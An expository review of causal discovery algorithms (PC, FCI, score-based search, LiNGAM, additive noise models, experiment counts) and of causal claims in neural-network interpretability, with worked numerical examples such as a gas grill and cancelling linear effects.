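# Can interpretability and causal discovery methods find true causal structure without a human hypothesis?

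## What the question means and where human hypotheses enter

Researchers use causal discovery, a branch of statistics and machine learning, to try to work out from data which quantities in a system affect which others. A causal discovery algorithm takes a table of measurements, such as the activity of many genes across many cells, and returns a diagram with arrows between the columns. Mechanistic interpretability is narrower. Its researchers try to describe how the computation inside a trained neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, turns an input into an output. The claim that part of a network produces some behaviour is also a causal claim, and it faces many of the same difficulties as the claim that a gene produces a disease.

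Scientists often reach causal claims by guessing first and testing afterwards. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) describes this as the usual practice in one line of interpretability research, where an expert proposes an algorithm that the network might be running, then checks whether it does. This works only if the expert can come up with a guess. People can propose a procedure for two-digit addition because they have mastered addition, but nobody has a comparable procedure for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Even on easy tasks, the natural guess can be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). A person might carry digits, but the network used a strategy based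 on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

A method that needed no guess would therefore be worth having. Whether any existing method qualifies depends on how we define "guess" and "finding the structure."

### A three-variable example

A structural causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each. The equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and, where needed, some independent noise: X = f(direct causes of X, U), where U is the noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill, which cuts down conveniently to three variables: the gas level G, the flame F and the doneness of the meat M, each on a scale from 0 to 3. The equations are

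- F = G × I, where I is 1 if someone presses the igniter and 0 otherwise
- M = F × P, where P is 1 if someone has put the meat on and 0 otherwise

Suppose I and P vary from evening to evening for reasons unrelated to the gas or each other, so they act as noise. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, so here it is G → F → M.

An intervention sets a variable, or changes how it is produced, from outside. It replaces that variable's equation and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the gas is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, so the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone overrides the burner, pours in kerosene and lights it to give a flame of 1, the equation for F becomes F = 1 and the meat comes out rare (M = 1). The gas level stays at 3 because the change travels only forwards along the arrows.

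Imagine next a person who has never seen a grill and has only a log of the three numbers over thousands of evenings. She finds that all three rise and fall together, and also that on evenings with the same flame, the gas level gives no further information about the meat. This rules out some graphs. If gas and meat were independent causes of the flame (G → F ← M), they would be unrelated overall and related once she held the flame fixed, which is the reverse of what she sees. But three graphs fit her log equally well:

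- G → F → M
- G ← F ← M
- G ← F → M

*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of how people reason about causes, calls the first two graphs chains and the last a fork. The three graphs form an equivalence class, the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart, and adding more evenings to the log would not change that.

A causal structure is identifiable when the available evidence, under stated assumptions, leaves only one answer or one class of equivalent answers. Here the log narrows the answer to a class of three graphs but can't show which of them is right. Even this requires assuming that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones (causal sufficiency), and that the independence in the log comes from the shape of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel (faithfulness). Identifiability depends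 on the evidence as well as the system, so one experiment can then single out the graph. If she sets the flame herself and only the meat responds, the graph is G → F → M. If only the gas responds, the arrows run the other way, and if both respond, the flame is their common cause.

### An unknown graph and a known one

Researchers who study the outside world are mostly in the same position as the person with the log. They do not know the graph, they may not have measured every relevant variable, and experiments are slow, expensive or unethical. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) give the example of a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so comparing participants with everyone else mixes the effect of the programme with the effects of education and motivation.

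A neural network puts the researcher in a very different position. The network is a long chain of arithmetic, and the number a unit computes for a given input is called its activation. Anyone with the network's weights can read off the whole computation graph, record every activation exactly and overwrite any of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, remark that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about such a system. They contrast it with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or manipulate the small parts that precisely.

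Researchers lack a simpler description that remains correct under intervention. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and someone describes it as adding the units, keeping a carry and then adding the tens. The carry is a variable in this description, but it is not in the list of activations. To be right, the description must give correct sums, and setting its carry to 1 must also predict what the network outputs when someone sets the corresponding activations to the values that stand for a carry of 1. Causal abstraction is the formal name for this relation between a simple causal model and a detailed one.

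"True causal structure" therefore means two different things. For the grill, given the three variables, only one graph is right. For a network, the full computation graph is already true but of little use to a reader, and several simplifications at different levels of detail could all be correct. Even with exact control, intervening on a large model takes a lot of work. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper that argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, that such interventions take many runs in practice and that people must then judge the outputs.

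### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions as a ladder with three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not in general answer a question from the level above. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with one example, a language model that refuses harmful requests.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused or complied, and records the activations at some layer. If a simple classifier can predict refusal from those activations, refusal is decodable from the layer. In symbols, p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where h is the activations and y is the model's response. Decodability does not show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model uses the information there. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the recorded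 activations and the refusal.

The resulting error can be large. In an invented case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a potassium deficiency makes a woman likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines, but bananas have no effect on migraines. With the probabilities given there, her chance of a migraine is about 65% on days when she eats a banana and 12% on days when she does not. If someone else decided whether she ate one, her chance would be 26% either way.

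At the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites the activations with chosen values h̃, lets the rest of the network run, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. The "do" means that the researcher set the values instead of letting the network compute them. If the two rates differ, intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions tested. The difference does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network may be able to produce the same effect, or that the result will hold for untested jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals).

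A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened. For example, if a model complied with a harmful prompt, what change to its activations would have made it refuse? The answer applies only to that run. Extending it to other prompts requires a structural model of how the variables interact.

The difference between the upper two levels is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads or tails makes no difference on average, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have won you $10,000.

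Data on averages often cannot settle a question of this kind. Suppose that 11% of people exposed to asbestos develop lung cancer, compared with 6% of similar unexposed people, and that Ted was exposed and developed it. We want the probability that he would have avoided the cancer without the exposure. If asbestos never protects anyone, 6 of every 11 exposed patients would have fallen ill anyway, so the probability for Ted is 5/11, or about 45%. If instead the 6% are all people who fall ill only when unexposed, the probability is 100%. The Encyclopedia's calculation shows that the figures are consistent with any value from 5/11 to 100%. A randomised trial would not narrow this range, because no trial observes the same person both exposed and unexposed.

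How far this applies to networks is disputed. Joshi and colleagues argue that a proper counterfactual requires inferring the unobserved background factors from what happened, changing the variable, and recomputing with those factors held fixed. Activation patching, a standard experiment that replaces an activation with its value from another input, performs only the second step, and on their account most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions. This seems too strict for raw activations, because a network without random sampling has no hidden background factors. The prompt and the weights fix everything, so running the same prompt again with one activation changed gives the counterfactual answer that nobody can get for Ted. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. But a question about a concept,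 such as "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?", has no definite answer until someone specifies which activation values count as recognition, and different values may lead to different outputs.

Published claims often do not make clear which level they belong to. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the evidence behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supports. They sorted claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use loosely, so the figure does not measure how many findings are false.

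### Where a person can supply the answer

A method can run automatically and still return something a person put in beforehand. A person can choose the variables, the behaviour and the inputs used to represent it, the form an explanation may take, the candidate algorithm, the score and its passing threshold, and the names of the parts.

The variables have to be chosen before the causal arrows between them, because whether one variable is a direct cause of another depends on which others are included. If the flame is left out of the grill's log, the gas becomes a direct cause of the meat cooking. Some variables do not even support a clear intervention. Wang and colleagues cite obesity, defined as a body mass index above 30, as a cause of heart disease, but obesity is a standard example of an ill-defined treatment. In a neural network, the obvious candidates for variables are the units that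 engineers built, such as single neurons, attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) and whole layers. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a network does not divide naturally into these units, citing evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things and that some representations spread over several layers.

The behaviour is a human choice as well. A researcher studying how a model does arithmetic, or how it works out who received a gift in a sentence, has to define that behaviour with a set of examples. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how much the choice of examples matters for circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections said to produce a behaviour. They wrote several versions of the same task, varying the syntax, complexity or subject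 matter, found a circuit for each version, and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs, only 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither, so the choice of examples partly determined which circuit was found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise warns that different prompts, input distributions and extraction settings can yield other, equally valid circuits for the same task.

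Human hypotheses also enter, less visibly, through limits on the form an explanation can take. The usual circuit-finding procedure averages its measurements over all the examples and returns one circuit. Rai and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot show when a network handles half of the examples in one way and half in another. Similarly, a causal discovery algorithm that searches only graphs without loops cannot return a feedback loop.

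Human hypotheses enter most obviously through the candidate algorithm, which an expert supplies whole in the tests that Saulus and colleagues describe. In a milder version, which Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability, researchers start from a list of human concepts and look for the parts of the network that match. The alternative, reverse engineering, starts by dividing the network into parts. Researchers then form hypotheses about what each part does, so their hypotheses do not determine how the network is divided.

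Someone then has to decide how faithful a circuit must be, meaning how well that part of the network must reproduce the whole network's behaviour. In the workflow that Rai and colleagues describe, researchers rank the connections and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness score, generally at least 80%. The network doesn't determine this target, and a stricter one may require more connections.

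Researchers name their findings last, and readers tend to remember the names best. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations that separates honest answers from dishonest ones and calls it "honesty". If the honest answers in the sample were also more formal, the researcher could just as well have called it "formality". Joshi and colleagues argue that the label belongs to the pattern together with the examples used for the contrast, not to the pattern alone.

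### Hypotheses and assumptions

These inputs include both hypotheses and assumptions. A hypothesis is a specific proposal, made before the method runs, about which variables exist, how they are connected or what algorithm they carry out. An assumption is a general condition on what the answer may look like. As a rough test, an assumption would still make sense if applied to a different system. "Each variable has only a few direct causes" passes this test, while "The gas level affects the flame" is a hypothesis because it makes sense only for a system with gas and a flame.

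A method that needs no hypotheses can still need assumptions. The best-known example is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Nobody tells it which features to look for, but accurate reconstruction alone does not determine them. If one set of features reproduces the activations, any reversible remixing of that set, with a matching change in the decoder, reproduces them equally well. A feature that represents speech in one solution may therefore be a blend of speech and music in another. Requiring that only a few features be active rules out many remixings, but several sparse solutions can still score about the same. Joshi and colleagues describe this as relocating human supervision from labelled examples to the design of the method and the interpretation of its results.

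Saulus and colleagues make the same exchange, replacing the expert's candidate algorithm with two assumptions and learning the simple model from low-level measurements. They assume that a small number of hidden factors carry all the influence among the many low-level variables, and that each factor has some variables tied to it alone. Nobody has to say what the factors mean or which variables are the tied ones. They prove that, under these conditions, the factors are identifiable up to trivial relabelling. The proof gives no guarantee for systems that violate the conditions.

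The boundary between assumptions and hypotheses is not perfectly sharp. Telling an algorithm that the gas level comes before the meat rules out particular arrows in a particular system, so it is a partial hypothesis, even though it looks like background knowledge. Usage also varies. Rai and colleagues call ordinary circuit-finding "hypothesis-driven" because it presumes that one mechanism handles the whole task. Researchers presume this for every task, so it is an assumption as the term is used here, though their choice of examples is closer to a hypothesis.

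Assumptions can be as wrong as hypotheses, and they are harder to catch because they often go unstated. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for explicit statements of assumptions in ten interpretability papers. None had a section devoted to them, and six discussed them in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic publication details, so it is weak evidence about the papers' main text. Lin and Liu also argue, independently of these counts, that "validation is not identification": a high score shows that a description fits the tests someone ran, but a rival description might fit them too. For example, a successful patching experiment supports a claim about one pathway only if we assume that the patch did not activate a dormant parallel one.

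A method can reasonably be called successful, then, if it recovers the right equivalence class without a specific human hypothesis, under stated, checkable assumptions. How small the class must be depends on the use. According to Joshi and colleagues, a researcher who only wants to sort inputs into two groups can tolerate any linear remixing of the recovered variables. Steering a model's behaviour may require only that a group of related variables stay separate from the rest, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering individual variables.

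## Learning a causal graph from observations alone

In theory, some causal discovery algorithms come close to finding true causal structure without a human hypothesis. Someone chooses the variables and records them many times, but nobody proposes a graph. The algorithm returns a graph or a class of graphs, and a theorem guarantees that the result is correct under certain conditions. These conditions vary by method, and the data can't fully confirm them.

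### Chains, forks and colliders

A rule called d-separation extends the reasoning about the grill's log to graphs of any size. It lets us tell from the arrows alone which variables should be independent when we hold others fixed. Holding a variable fixed here means looking only at cases where it has a given value, not intervening on it.

The rule rests on three patterns. In a chain or a fork, as in the log, holding the middle variable fixed removes the relation between the two ends. In a collider, where both arrows point to the middle variable, holding it fixed creates a relation between the ends. For example, the gas level and the igniter both affect the flame, and they are unrelated to each other overall. Among evenings with no flame, however, the gas level carries information about the igniter, although neither affects the other. If the gas was at 3, nobody can have pressed the igniter,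 but if it was at 0, someone may have. Looking only at evenings when the meat stayed raw has a similar but weaker effect, because the meat depends on the flame.

Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, give the general definition. A set of variables S blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S
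- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in S

S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

Two conditions connect the graph to the data. The Markov condition requires two variables to be independent given a set of variables S whenever S d-separates them in the graph. This means that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects can provide further information about it. Conversely, the faithfulness condition requires every independence in the data to correspond to a d-separation in the graph.

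These definitions show why more data cannot separate the chain from the fork. By the rules of conditional probability, the same joint distribution of gas, flame and meat can be written in three ways:

p(g) p(f | g) p(m | f) = p(f) p(g | f) p(m | f) = p(m) p(f | m) p(g | f)

The left-hand expression follows the arrows of G → F → M, the middle one follows the fork, and the right-hand one follows the reversed chain. The three graphs can produce the same set of distributions.

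Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and all the graphs equivalent to a given one make up its Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved around 1990 that two acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among those whose two causes are not joined. Researchers draw the class as one diagram, with an arrow where all members agree on an edge's direction and a plain line where they differ.

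Graphs in the same Markov equivalence class can predict very different experimental results. In *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, Ni (2026) considers a chain X → Y → W in which each unit of X adds b to Y and each unit of Y adds c to W. Raising X by one unit raises W by bc in the chain, but has no effect on W in the fork (X ← Y → W) or the reversed chain (X ← Y ← W).

### The PC algorithm

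The best-known way to recover the class is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991 and named after themselves. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes its steps, which can be illustrated with the grill example. Suppose that the log now has a fourth column for whether anyone pressed the igniter (I), and that gusts of wind sometimes lower the flame.

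1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line. Four variables give six lines.
2. Test each pair for independence with nothing held fixed. Gas and igniter are independent, so delete the line between them and record that the empty set separated them.
3. Repeat the tests with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then two, and so on. Gas and meat are independent given the flame, and so are igniter and meat. Delete both lines and record the flame as the separator. Three lines remain: G – F, I – F and F – M.
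4. Find each pair of unjoined variables with a common neighbour. If the neighbour is not in their recorded separator, it must be a collider. The flame was not needed to separate gas from igniter, so the arrows are G → F ← I.
5. Orient any remaining line for which only one direction avoids a new collider or a loop. An arrow from meat to flame would make the flame a collider between gas and meat, which step 3 ruled out. The last arrow is therefore F → M.

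The algorithm has recovered the entire graph, whereas the three-column log left three possible graphs. It did this without anyone proposing an arrow, but it relied on someone's decision to record the igniter, because without that variable there would have been no collider to start from.

With a finite log, each step depends on a statistical test. For continuous data, this is usually Fisher's Z test, which uses the partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two variables after a linear regression on the ones held fixed. With 1,000 observations, one variable held fixed and a 1% significance level, the test treats any partial correlation smaller than about 0.08 as zero. It may therefore miss a weak but real dependence and remove a true line from the graph. It may also detect a dependence that doesn't exist and leave a spurious line. Either mistake can lead to others, because the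 later steps use the recorded separators to orient other lines. The original algorithm could also return different graphs when someone reordered the columns, a defect that a later version, PC-stable, removes.

The number of tests can also grow exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has, so PC suits graphs with few arrows per variable.

### Hidden common causes and feedback

PC requires causal sufficiency and acyclicity as well as the Markov and faithfulness conditions. The Markov condition is the least controversial of the four. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) point out in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that it holds whenever a structural causal model with independent noise describes the chosen variables. It fails when the noise terms are dependent, most obviously because two variables share an unmeasured cause. In the simplest case, from Peters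 and colleagues, Z causes both X and Y but is missing from the data. No acyclic graph on X and Y alone is then correct. The graph needs an arrow between them to account for their correlation, but experiments on either variable would show no effect on the other.

PC's output does not show when this happens. In a variant of Ni's example, a hidden variable H affects both X and Y, while Y still affects W. X and W remain independent given Y, so PC returns X – Y – W, as it would for an unconfounded chain. If X has no effect on Y, H enters both with a coefficient of 1, and H and the noise terms all have variance 1, Ni's formula for the regression of Y on X gives a slope of 0.5, all of it due to H.

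The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) does not assume causal sufficiency. It begins as PC does, then runs additional tests for pairs that are related only through hidden variables. Its output is a partial ancestral graph, in which each end of a line has one of three marks. An arrowhead at Y on the line between X and Y means Y does not cause X. A tail at X means X causes Y, perhaps indirectly. A circle means the tests do not determine whether the mark should be an arrowhead or a tail. Two arrowheads (X ↔ Y) mean neither variable causes the other and they share a hidden cause.

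For the three-column grill log, FCI leaves a circle at every end. With the igniter included, it puts arrowheads at the flame and circles at the gas and igniter ends, because the gas level might share a hidden cause with the flame instead of affecting it. It still returns F → M as a definite causal arrow. If some hidden variable affected both flame and meat, the flame would be a collider between that variable and the gas. Gas and meat would then be related on evenings with the same flame, and they are not. So FCI can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause from observations alone, given the faithfulness condition. It requires many more tests, and its diagram often has many circles.

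Feedback can be as hard to notice as a hidden cause. Suppose that X and Y each add half their value to the other, both have independent noise of variance 1, and the system settles before anyone measures it. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 0.8, but raising X by 1 by hand would raise Y by only 0.5. If Y also affects W, then X and W are again independent given Y, and PC again returns X – Y – W. Every graph in that class has only one arrow between X and Y, so all of them are wrong. According to Ni, FCI's output remains valid for some models with feedback, though it does not identify a unique set of loops.

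### When two influences cancel

The faithfulness condition fails when influences cancel. Kugler and colleagues supply a set of equations that shows how much damage this can do:

- X1 = N1
- X2 = X1 + N2
- X3 = 2·X1 − X2 + N3

They use non-Gaussian noise. Suppose instead that the noise terms N1, N2 and N3 are independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true graph's arrows are X1 → X2, X1 → X3 and X2 → X3.

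Substituting gives X2 = N1 + N2 and X3 = N1 − N2 + N3. The noise terms they share contribute +1 (N1) and −1 (N2) to their covariance, so it is 0. X2 directly affects X3, but the relation produced by their common cause X1 exactly offsets this effect. For Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence.

PC therefore deletes the line between X2 and X3 in its first round of tests and records the empty set as their separator. It keeps the other two lines because X1 has a correlation of 0.71 with X2 and 0.58 with X3. X1 is now joined to both X2 and X3, which are not joined to each other, and it is not in their separator, so PC marks it as a collider (X2 → X1 ← X3). The resulting graph omits one true arrow and reverses the other two.

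Acting on this graph would be a mistake, because it predicts that raising X1 changes neither X2 nor X3, while in the true system raising X1 by one unit raises both by one unit. More data would not reveal the error, because the wrong graph fits the distribution perfectly. If X2 and X3 are independent with variances 2 and 3, and X1 = X2/2 + X3/3 plus noise of variance 1/6, the joint distribution is exactly the one the true equations generate. Peters and colleagues construct a similar pair of models.

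The faithfulness condition is often defended on the grounds that exact cancellation requires a coincidence. In linear Gaussian models, the coefficients that produce it form a set of measure zero, so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never cancel exactly. With finite data, however, approximate cancellation is enough to cause errors. If the coefficient 2 in the third equation were 1.9, the correlation between X2 and X3 would be about −0.04. With 1,000 observations and a 1% significance level, the test would miss it roughly nine times in ten, and PC would usually make the same three errors.

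Kugler and colleagues cite work by Uhler and others on a stricter condition, which requires every relevant partial correlation to exceed a fixed threshold. The linear Gaussian models that violate this condition have nonzero measure, and their share grows quickly with the number of variables and arrows, so we can't dismiss these violations as coincidences.

The faithfulness condition can also fail when causes determine their effect exactly. Without wind at the grill, the gas and igniter together determine the flame, so the flame doesn't vary once both are held fixed. A constant is independent of everything, so PC deletes the line between flame and meat. In the earlier example, gusts of wind prevented this by making the flame vary even with the gas and igniter fixed. Each activation in a neural network is an exact function of the values that feed into it, so anyone who ran PC on a network's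 activations would face the same difficulty.

### Searching by score

Score-based methods score each candidate graph and search for the best one, instead of running separate independence tests. *Embracing Discrete Search* (Wienöbst, Henckel and Weichwald, 2025) uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L), where k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the graph. Lower scores are better, so adding an arrow helps only if the improved fit lowers the score by more than the extra parameter raises it.

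Scoring every graph is possible only up to about 30 variables. GES (Greedy Equivalence Search), a standard alternative, starts with no arrows and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the score. When no addition helps, it removes arrows in the same way. Chickering proved in 2002 that, under the usual conditions, GES finds the right equivalence class with unlimited data. With limited data, it can stop before reaching the best graph because no single change improves the score.

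Wienöbst and colleagues' algorithm, FLOP (Fast Learning of Order and Parents), searches over orderings of the variables instead. Arrows may run only from earlier variables to later ones, so loops cannot occur. FLOP chooses each variable's direct causes from the variables before it so as to lower the score. It then moves one variable to another position and keeps the change if the total score falls. When no move lowers the score, it swaps a few variables at random and searches again from there, repeating this for as long as the user allows.

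Neither method can tell equivalent graphs apart, because BIC gives them the same score. A better search also doesn't help when the score favours the wrong graph. In the Gaussian example above, the reversed graph fits as well as the true one and has one fewer arrow. With 1,000 observations, its penalty is lower by ln(1,000), or about 6.9, so a perfect search would almost always return it. Wrong graphs can also score better than the true one without exact cancellation. On one family of simulated networks, Wienöbst and colleagues found that FLOP usually returned a graph that scored slightly better than the true graph.

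### Getting directions from the noise

To determine a causal direction that conditional independence leaves open, a method has to restrict the equations relating the variables. Without a restriction, any joint distribution of two variables fits both directions. Ni shows how to write Y as a function of X and independent noise, and X as a function of Y and independent noise.

LiNGAM (the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) assumes that every effect is linear and that the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped). A toy example shows why the shape of the noise matters. Let X and N each be +1 or −1, set by separate coin tosses, and let Y = X + N. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of one half and leaves the residual (X − N)/2. This residual is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and always 1 or −1 when Y is 0. It is uncorrelated with Y but depends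 on it, so only X → Y fits a linear model with independent noise. If X and N were Gaussian, the residuals would be independent in both directions, and this test could not tell which variable was the cause.

Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2012), in *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, extend this to many variables with independent component analysis (ICA), a technique that separates mixed signals into independent sources. Here the sources are the noise terms. Applied to the X1–X3 equations with non-Gaussian noise and enough data, ICA recovers these three combinations:

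- X1, which equals N1
- X2 − X1, which equals N2
- X3 − 2·X1 + X2, which equals N3

It returns them in arbitrary order and with arbitrary scaling, so each combination must then be matched to a variable. Only the last combination contains X3, so it belongs to X3. Of the other two, only X2 − X1 contains X2, so it belongs to X2, and the remaining one belongs to X1. Acyclicity guarantees that exactly one such matching exists. Rescaling each combination so that its own variable has coefficient 1, then moving the other terms to the opposite side, recovers the original equations, including the effect of −1 that PC missed.

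LiNGAM therefore succeeds here without covariance-based tests or the faithfulness condition. It does need causal sufficiency because, as *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (2012) notes, a hidden common cause typically makes the noise terms dependent. Not every noise term has to be non-Gaussian, since *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) proves the result with up to one Gaussian term. But nearly Gaussian noise provides little information about direction in a finite sample.

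Additive noise models drop the assumption of linearity and instead assume that Y = f(X) + N, where f may be curved but the noise N must be independent of X. Suppose Y is X² plus a little noise. A large Y then means that X is either well above or well below zero, while a small Y means that X is close to zero. The spread of X depends on Y, so no equation of the form X = g(Y) + independent noise can fit. Peters and colleagues prove that the causal direction can be recovered in nearly all such models. If X and N are both Gaussian, the direction is ambiguous only when f is a straight line.

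For more than two variables, their algorithm regresses each variable on all the others and looks for one whose residual is independent of them. That variable can come last in the causal order. The algorithm sets it aside, repeats the process on the rest, and then removes unnecessary arrows. Leaving out an intermediate variable can make the algorithm fail. Ni notes that the resulting relationship may not have additive noise, even if every direct effect does.

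Shimizu and colleagues suggest testing these restrictions by checking whether the recovered noise terms are independent and whether the estimated coefficients can be arranged without loops. A failed check shows that some assumption is wrong, but passing is weaker evidence, and they concede that observational data can never completely confirm the assumptions.

### Which assumptions to prefer

Kugler and colleagues argue that the field has no agreed reason for treating some of these assumptions as basic and others as exotic. They mainly compare the faithfulness condition with the less familiar covariance-faithfulness, which requires a partial correlation to be zero exactly when the graph d-separates the two variables. Unlike the faithfulness condition, which concerns every kind of statistical dependence, covariance-faithfulness concerns only what a covariance matrix can show. The two conditions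 coincide for Gaussian variables.

With non-Gaussian noise in the X1–X3 equations, X2 and X3 still have zero covariance although an arrow joins them, so covariance-faithfulness fails. But they are now dependent, because two sums that share non-Gaussian noise terms cannot be independent. There are no other independences either, so faithfulness holds. PC with an ideal independence test would keep all three lines, but it could not orient any of them because it would have no collider to start from. With Fisher's Z test, it would still delete the line between X2 and X3 and reverse the arrows.

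The reverse can also happen. In a second example, X3 depends on X1 and on a fair coin worth +1 or −1, and the sign of X2 determines whether the coin's value is reversed. Reversing the value leaves it equally likely to be +1 or −1, so X2 and X3 are independent given X1 despite the arrow between them, and faithfulness fails. Yet every partial correlation is non-zero, so covariance-faithfulness holds. This is less troubling for the faithfulness condition than it looks, because setting X2 to any value it normally takes would leave the distribution of X3 given X1 unchanged. Missing the arrow therefore matters only for counterfactual questions about individual cases.

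Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason to prefer the usual combination of faithfulness and restrictions such as linearity to covariance-faithfulness alone, since neither faithfulness condition implies the other and neither can be fully tested. The measure-zero defence supports both conditions equally, because its original form concerned linear Gaussian models. They also point out that FLOP uses only the covariance matrix. Its designers could have justified it by covariance-faithfulness, without assuming linear effects or Gaussian noise.

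Independence survives any reversible change of scale, such as replacing income with its logarithm, but zero correlation may not. Covariance-faithfulness therefore depends partly on how someone chose to record the data. This gives the faithfulness condition a real advantage on its own, but not when it is combined with the usual assumption of linearity, which also depends on the scale.

Peters and Bühlmann showed that a linear Gaussian graph is identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance. The variable with the smallest variance can then come first in the causal order. In the Gaussian version of the X1–X3 equations, the variances of X1, X2 and X3 are 1, 2 and 3, so X1 comes first. After regression on X1, the remaining variances of X2 and X3 are 1 and 2, so X2 comes next. Regressing X3 on X1 and X2 then gives coefficients of 2 and −1, which recovers the true graph from data on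 which PC reversed it.

Both methods used the same covariance matrix. PC went wrong because it assumed that no effects cancel, and the other method succeeded because it assumed equal noise. The data don't favour either assumption. The equal-noise assumption is also sensitive to units. Recording X1 in units a tenth the size would multiply its variance by 100, and the method would then put X1 last in the order. Whether to assume equal noise depends on what someone knows about how the measurements arose.

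Kugler and colleagues suggest other assumptions that researchers rarely treat as legitimate, such as a known order of events in time or an equivalence class with only one member. They want researchers to judge each assumption by when it is likely to fail, as well as by what it makes provable. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the assumptions behind common algorithms as unverifiable and usually hard to satisfy in real data.

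In practice, people often use expert knowledge to decide what the data leave undetermined. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) runs several algorithms on the same data and combines the results. When the algorithms disagree enough about an arrow's direction, the method asks an expert, who may be a person or a language model, for a hypothesis about that arrow.

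## Adding experiments and testing causal discovery algorithms

An expert can supply an arrow that the data leave open, but an experiment can often determine it without relying on opinion. For the Gaussian X1–X3 equations, PC returned a wrong graph in which X2 and X3 both affect X1, and no amount of passive observation could reveal the error. Suppose someone sets X1 to 2 in a hundred runs. X2 and X3 will both average about 2 under the true graph and about 0 under PC's. The standard errors are all below 0.2, so a hundred runs are enough to tell the two graphs apart.

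Setting X1 also cuts it off from its own causes, so these runs contain no information about what normally affects X1. Finding that out requires a different experiment or ordinary observation.

### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find every arrow in a causal graph of N variables. Each experiment randomises a chosen set of variables, possibly none, and records all N variables for long enough to establish every independence. They assume an acyclic graph, causal sufficiency, the faithfulness condition and no selection bias, meaning that the variables' values don't affect which cases enter the data.

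If an experimenter can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough to determine the causal structure of N variables, where N is at least three. In the worst case, all N − 1 are needed, even if the experimenter chooses each experiment after seeing the previous results. For three variables, there are 25 possible acyclic graphs. Suppose that in the true graph, A affects B, and both affect C.

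1. She randomises B. This cuts the arrow from A, so A and B become independent, while both remain related to C. C behaves as a collider, so A and B both affect it. Between A and B there is either an arrow from A to B or no arrow at all.
2. She randomises A. B still varies with A, so the arrow exists.

She needs far fewer experiments if she randomises several variables at once. For each pair, she needs an experiment that randomises one variable and leaves the other alone, which shows whether the first affects the second. She also needs one that could reveal an effect in the opposite direction, either by leaving both alone or by swapping their roles. With eight variables, she can number them from 000 to 111 in binary. In the first experiment she randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose second digit is 1, and in the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two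 numbers differ in at least one digit, so each pair gets an experiment that randomises only one of them. The only problem is variable 111, which she randomises every time, so she never sees what affects it. She can fix this by adding a fourth round in which she only observes.

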